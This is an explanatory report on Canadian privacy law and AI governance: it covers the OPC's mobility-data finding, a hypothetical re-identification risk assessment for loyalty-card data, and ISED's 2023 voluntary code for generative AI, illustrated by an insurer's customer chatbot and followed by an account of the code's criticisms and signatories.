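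The OPC asked whether there was a "serious possibility" that someone could identify an individual, using the data alone or with other available information. It did not accept that removing identifiers was enough. It cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of them. It therefore also considered the aggregation, the contracts and the limits on access. It concluded that together these measures had reduced the risk below the threshold, and it found the complaints "not well-founded".

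Kardash told the committee that he had acted in this investigation, so he was not a disinterested observer when he praised the work of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC). The finding supports his claim that Canadian law already considers context. It doesn't establish that Telus handled its customers' data lawfully, because the OPC did not assess whether the data providers had complied with privacy law.

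The case also shows that a correct legal answer can leave other concerns unresolved. The agency's privacy staff had concluded in September 2020, before the Telus contract, that the Privacy Act did not apply, and the OPC later agreed. The project still led to complaints and a parliamentary study. Therrien had told MPs that nobody could seriously argue that most users knew how their data would be used. In a brief on mobility data, Kate Robertson wrote that governments could use such data to change how they treat whole communities. Anonymization would not prevent that, so an assessment should continue even after the team decides that the data is not personal.

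### A hypothetical: training a model on loyalty-card records

A hypothetical grocery and pharmacy chain wants to train a model on two years of loyalty-card records. Its figures are invented, but the published benchmarks are real.

The team first writes down a testable purpose, such as forecasting how much of each product a store will need. "Improving the customer experience" would be too vague. The people affected include cardholders, staff who order stock, and shoppers without cards, whose purchases will not be in the model's data.

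The team then removes names, email addresses and card numbers, leaving birth year, gender and part of the postal code. Someone who knows these facts about a neighbour could search for matching records. If 11 records match, and the searcher knows the neighbour's is among them but has no other clue, the chance of picking the right one is 1/11, or about 9%. The smallest group of matching records determines the worst-case risk, even if most groups contain hundreds of people.

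| Smallest group | Chance of a correct match | Published benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | None of those below |
| 10 | 10% | Often cited for public release of less sensitive data |
| 11 | 9.1% | Health Canada's 0.09 threshold, after rounding |
| 20 | 5% | Cited for more sensitive data |

Health Canada's threshold comes from its guidance on publishing clinical information. The groups of 10 and 20 come from federal Treasury Board guidance, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada quoted. Under that guidance, no single minimum suits every release. Meeting any of these figures does not guarantee that a retailer has complied with PIPEDA. Pharmacy purchases can reveal an illness, so 20 would be a more sensible target than 11. The chain could reach it by grouping birth years into decades and removing the rarest combinations.

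The purchases themselves can identify people. The OPC cited research in which someone who knew a few facts about a Netflix subscriber could easily find that person's records in a database of film ratings. A detailed shopping history could be just as distinctive, and someone who knows a few of the purchases may be able to narrow the group of 11 to one person. The team should replace individual baskets with monthly totals by product category, then recalculate the risk.

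Controls reduce the risk further by making it less likely that someone will attempt a match. The overall risk is roughly the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If the chain assumes a 20% chance that someone with access will try, a group of 11 gives 0.2 × 1/11, or about 1.8%. On a public website, it would be safer to assume that someone will try, which puts the risk back at 9%. The 20% is a guess, and the OPC cautioned that such calculations depend on assumptions. For de-identified mobility data, the OPC expected at least a contractual ban on re-identification, a limit on who has access, and the ability to audit and monitor use, and the chain could adopt the same controls.

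If the records remain identifiable despite all this, they are still personal information, and the chain needs consent or another legal basis to train on them. It may not need them at all. The team could test this by training a second model on each store's total sales, with no customer records. If the forecasts are nearly as good, the chain should use this less intrusive method and not train on the loyalty data.

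If the loyalty data proves necessary, the team has to look for harms beyond re-identification. When all 11 people in a group buy insulin, someone who knows a neighbour is in the group learns about the neighbour's diabetes without knowing which record is theirs. The model could also reproduce details from its training data, or order too little for stores where few customers carry loyalty cards. The chain could exclude pharmacy purchases, try to extract customer records from the finished model, and compare the model's forecasts with actual sales in each neighbourhood.

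The governance committee should decide whether to approve the project and should record any remaining risks. The executive whose budget depends on the project should not vote. A small retailer without a committee could ask an outside reviewer to challenge the assessment.

Finally, the committee sets a review date, perhaps a year away, because shopping habits change and new outside data can make the people in old records easier to identify. A new data source, a security breach or a change of purpose should bring the review forward. If the marketing team asks after four months to use the model to decide which customers get discounts, the chain needs a new assessment before it agrees.

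## Using the 2023 voluntary code on generative AI

A firm that decides to go ahead with a generative AI system after assessing it still needs to choose safeguards. In September 2023 ISED, the federal department behind AIDA, published a voluntary code of conduct that lists 18 measures for organizations that develop or operate such systems. ISED meant the code to be used until AIDA took effect, but AIDA never did. Kardash did not discuss the code in his October 2023 testimony, and Osler's analysis of the code does not name him, so the advice below comes from other people or is inference.

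### From draft to final text in six weeks

ISED released a draft, *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI – Code of Practice*, on 16 August 2023. It addressed developers, deployers and operators, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI (Code of Practice)*. The law firm Blakes said the draft was meant to help those groups comply with AIDA later.

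ISED held seven roundtables, received 24 written submissions and heard from 92 groups and individuals in all, according to its report *What We Heard*. Some participants could not see the difference between a deployer and an operator. Others thought a system open to anyone, such as ChatGPT, carried different risks from a tool that only a company's staff can use.

Osler held an AccessPrivacy workshop on the draft on 30 August. *ISED's Voluntary Code of Conduct* (Simon Hodgett, Sam Ip and Alannah Safnuk, 2023), the firm's analysis of the final text, reports that the Minister received a copy of the session. Osler's announcement of an October 2025 workshop, *AccessPrivacy Workshop* (2025), described sending the recording to ISED as consistent with past workshops. Kardash co-chaired the 2025 workshop. He may well have had a similar role in 2023, but that is a guess, because no available source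 documents his part in the earlier workshop.

The final text appeared on 27 September and took effect immediately. It reduced the three roles to two, developers and managers, and added measures for systems open to the public, but it was weaker in some respects. Baldridge and Sandhu compared the two versions in *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, written for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a technology and society research centre at the University of Toronto. They found that ISED had dropped specific requirements for meaningful explanations and human oversight. The heading "Human Oversight and Monitoring" stayed, but the measures under it cover monitoring and incident records.

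Charles Morgan, a lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, called the process "remarkably opaque" and said the government had missed the chance for broad public consultation (Gruske (2023), in *Businesses slow to sign on to Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI*). His criticism was partly unfair, since anyone could take part, but the consultation lasted only about six weeks and ISED lists just three submissions from unaffiliated Canadians.

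### What developers and managers commit to

The code (ISED, 2023) commits signatories to work toward six outcomes and assigns each measure to developers, managers or both. In the table, "public only" marks measures that apply only to widely available systems.

| Outcome | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability: firms know their role and manage risk | Set up a risk management framework; share information with related firms; use several lines of defence, including outside audits before release (public only) | Set up a risk management framework; share information with related firms |
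| Safety: firms assess and reduce risks before deployment | Assess foreseeable harms; reduce them; give guidance to firms that use the system | Assess foreseeable harms |
| Fairness and equity: firms address unequal effects at each phase | Check and curate training data; test for biased output | None |
| Transparency: consumers and experts have enough information | Publish capabilities and limits; describe training data; offer a free way to detect generated content (all public only) | Identify as AI any system that people could mistake for a human |
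| Human oversight and monitoring: firms watch the system in use | Keep a database of reported incidents; provide updates | Monitor for harm; tell the developer or restrict use |
| Validity and robustness: the system works as intended and resists attack | Test widely; have people try to break it; benchmark it; assess and reduce cybersecurity risk | Assess and reduce cybersecurity risk (public only) |

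A firm's workload under the code depends heavily on its role. A developer has 12 measures to carry out, or 16 for a public system, while a manager has five or six. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the code's definition of developing includes choosing methods, processing datasets, building models and testing, while managing includes putting a system into operation and controlling its parameters.

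Short accounts of the code can mislead a firm about its commitments. According to the launch announcement, the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), "organizations" will test for bias throughout a system's life, but the code assigns that testing only to developers. Hodgett and colleagues mention cybersecurity assessments only for developers, but the code also assigns them to managers of publicly available systems. A firm deciding what to promise should work from ISED's table of measures.

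### A hypothetical: an insurer's customer chatbot

A hypothetical home insurer puts a chatbot on its public website to answer questions about coverage and claims. A vendor built and hosts the chatbot, which runs on the vendor's own language model. The insurer supplies the policy documents, chooses which topics the chatbot may discuss and can switch it off.

The insurer should first check that the code applies. The code addresses generative systems with general-purpose capabilities. Customer service tools adapted from these systems have a narrower range of risks under the code, but those risks still need attention. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* excludes specific, low-risk functions such as grammar correction. A chatbot that could wrongly tell a flooded homeowner that a policy covers the damage is not low-risk, so the insurer should treat the code as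 applying to it.

The insurer is a manager, which ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* defines as an organization that operates an AI system to provide a product or service to users. It would also be a developer if it fine-tuned the model on old claims, or if its own engineers designed the chatbot around a model they reached through an API, because the guide treats fine-tuning and system design as development. The insurer would then have to go through the developer measures for the parts it built.

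As the manager of a public system, the organization has six measures to carry out. The guide suggests steps for each but says it is not a checklist, so the evidence below is inferred from those steps.

| Measure | Evidence the insurer would keep |
|---|---|
| Risk management framework | A document naming who decides and how quickly they must respond; a shutdown policy; training records; a log of versions and changes |
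| Sharing information | Notes of meetings with the vendor; risk findings exchanged with it; contributions to an industry working group |
| Assessment of foreseeable harms | A dated assessment ranking risks by likelihood and severity, with scenarios for misuse and for vulnerable customers; results of attempts to make the chatbot fail |
| Identification as AI | A screenshot of the notice in each version; the standard wording for chat, email and phone |
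| Monitoring | Samples of reviewed conversations; complaints; error rates for different groups of customers; reports to the vendor and its replies |
| Cybersecurity | Security test results; audit dates; records of repairs; a response plan; a list of who can edit the documents the chatbot reads |

The last item in the table matters because the code mentions data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from or relies on. The insurer doesn't train the model, but an altered policy document could have much the same effect on its customers.

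If the chatbot wrongly tells people that the basic policy covers sewer backup, ISED expects the manager to fix what it can, perhaps by correcting a document or blocking the topic. If the fault needs the developer's attention, the manager reports it, and the developer tracks the incident and updates the system as needed. The insurer's file should show when the first complaint arrived, when someone blocked the topic, what the vendor did, and which customers received the wrong answer. The code does not expressly call for the insurer to contact those customers, but the insurer should do so after the Air Canada ruling.

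The six measures have two weaknesses for this insurer. The first is that none of a manager's measures covers fairness, even though the chatbot might understand some customers less well than others. The guide partly makes up for this by suggesting that managers ask vendors for bias test results across diverse populations and monitor performance by demographic group. The insurer could add fairness to its own list as a seventh measure.

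The insurer also depends on a vendor that may not have signed the code. Developers are supposed to tell firms that use their systems what the systems are suitable for and what the developers have done about the risks. If the vendor hasn't committed to this, the insurer has to get that commitment by contract. The guide also recommends asking for documentation of testing, training data sources and known limitations before buying, when the insurer has the most bargaining power.

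### Whether to sign

The insurer could do all of this without signing the code. Signing would turn its internal policy into a public commitment that covers more than the chatbot. The Government of Canada announced new signatories in March 2025 in *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes a pledge to apply the code to their operations when developing and managing generative AI. An insurer that signed because of its chatbot would also have to consider the writing assistant its claims staff use.

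Signatories also promise to support a responsible AI ecosystem in Canada by helping develop standards, working with researchers and supporting public education. They commit to prioritizing human rights, accessibility and environmental sustainability, and to using AI to address "the most pressing global challenges of our time". A home insurer would struggle to identify evidence that it had met that last commitment.

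How much customers care about a signature depends on who they are. An article on Mondaq advises that following a voluntary code can improve stakeholder confidence and prepare a firm for future legislation, but a firm could get much of that benefit without signing. Few people buying home insurance are likely to check ISED's list of signatories, which includes no insurers. A software vendor has more to gain from being on the list. The managers' guide advises buyers to make vendors demonstrate compliance with relevant frameworks and standards, and sales teams can easily point to a signature, although it proves only that the vendor made the promise.

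Evidence costs a firm nearly the same whether or not it signs the code, provided it intends to do what it says. Participants in the 2023 consultation worried that small companies could not manage several lines of defence or red teaming (adversarial testing). The final code applies neither measure to managers, so a firm that only operates a vendor's system avoids the most expensive work. A small developer still has to do red teaming, and needs outside audits if its system is public. Signing adds the cost of keeping the code's wider promises and checking every new generative tool against them.

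The strongest reason for caution is legal. Morgan warned, "There's liability if you misrepresent what you do", whether in a privacy policy or any other public commitment. His warning applies equally to a firm that advertises that it follows the code without signing it. He told Gruske that no client should make a commitment it cannot keep, and that a company should examine its own practices before signing. He did not think his clients necessarily needed to sign, but he wanted them to have policies covering many of the same issues.

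Signing the code doesn't appear to give a firm any legal protection. The code does not change a firm's existing legal duties, including those under PIPEDA, so a signatory that mishandles personal information is in the same position as any other firm. It may even be in a worse position, since a claimant could use the pledge to show what the firm itself considered responsible. This last point is an inference and does not come from a reported ruling.

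The certification program in this year's national AI strategy might give the insurer a better reason to sign. The law firm BLG (2026) notes that how much the proposed Canada Trusted AI Certification matters will depend on its design, including whether it is voluntary and whether it protects certified firms from regulatory scrutiny. Until that is clear, the insurer would probably do best to adopt the six measures and see whether its records hold up for a year. It could then sign if a business partner asked it to.

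### Criticisms of the code

Gruske predicted in October 2023 that the code would have very little legal or practical significance, and few companies had signed it. CTV News' *Ottawa rolls out voluntary code of conduct for AI* had reported a week earlier that a dozen organizations had signed at the launch. Morgan thought people were still trying to work out what the code was, but he believed it had persuasive power, and he valued its specific measures and its distinction between developers and managers. The insurer example supports his view of the measures, since the code yields a usable task list in an afternoon.

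Baldridge and Sandhu had more detailed complaints. The code sets no standard for data quality and does not deal with copyrighted material in training data. It gives people no way to opt out of dealing with an AI system and no defined process for seeking redress. It also does not require large companies to help small ones, and it does not provide for educating users.

Some of these gaps were deliberate, or at least had supporters. Several participants in the consultation opposed adding privacy and copyright because existing laws covered them and overlapping guidance could cause confusion. The managers' guide, which the government released in March 2025, fills some of the other gaps. It recommends having a human in the loop, creating several feedback channels for users and affected parties, and giving users clear guidance. It also refers small firms to the Canadian standard that Osler lists.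 But its suggested steps don't include a right to opt out or to receive compensation. A firm can easily offer an opt-out by putting a "speak to a person" button in the chat window.

Daniel Therrien made the broadest criticism. At the October 2023 hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, an MP asked him whether industry could be trusted to regulate itself. He replied that the previous 20 years had shown the limits of self-regulation, and that "Self-regulation alone is not enough." He still wanted codes of practice to work alongside an act and regulations, and thought it would be a mistake to regulate AI too precisely too soon. He also accepted that Champagne, the minister, was offering self-regulation only as a temporary measure.

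That was a reasonable defence of the code in 2023, but it no longer works. The launch announcement called the code a "critical bridge" to AIDA, but Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the June 2026 strategy announces no new omnibus AI statute. Lawyers interviewed in Mach's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (2026) expected safeguards to come through several laws instead. Existing laws still apply to the insurer's chatbot, but they leave some measures voluntary, such as general testing before release, and the temporary arrangement for those measures is now indefinite.

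### Osler's forecast and the list of signatories

Hodgett and colleagues expected in 2023 that the code would be "widely referenced across various Canadian industries". They also expected AIDA to follow, which would have given companies a stronger reason to take notice of it.

The list of signatories grew slowly and then stopped growing. A new group joined 30 earlier signatories in November 2024, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *CNIB, HP, Interac join feds' voluntary code of conduct on AI development*. Six more organizations, including CIBC and Intel, brought the total to 46 in March 2025, two months after AIDA died. ISED's list still had 46 names in June 2026. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* counts more than 3,500 Canadian firms developing AI. Even if every signatory were one of them, they would make up little more than 1%, though many of the 3,500 probably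 don't build the kind of system the code covers.

Which organizations have not signed the code is more informative than how many have. ISED lists ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples of systems that should follow it, but none of the companies behind them has signed. Cohere, Canada's best-known model developer, has signed. CIBC is the only big bank to sign. BMO, Scotiabank, TD, Sun Life, Desjardins and the life and health insurers' association also took part in the consultation but have not signed.

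Organizations can refer to the code without signing it, however, and some evidence suggests they do. In September 2024, an industry working group adapted the code for critical infrastructure operators in CFDIR's *Operationalizing The GenAI Voluntary Code Of Conduct For Canadian Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024). The OECD's policy database entry, *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026), still described the code in the present tense in July 2026. Companies may also have copied its measures into internal policies and vendor contracts that outsiders never see. Osler's forecast therefore looks right about guidance documents but unproven about ordinary business practice.

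ISED has left the code in place, but its answers to frequently asked questions are out of date and still describe AIDA as being before Parliament. The federal government is still interested in voluntary commitments. In November 2026, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration, alongside companies including Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list of signatories to Canada's own code.
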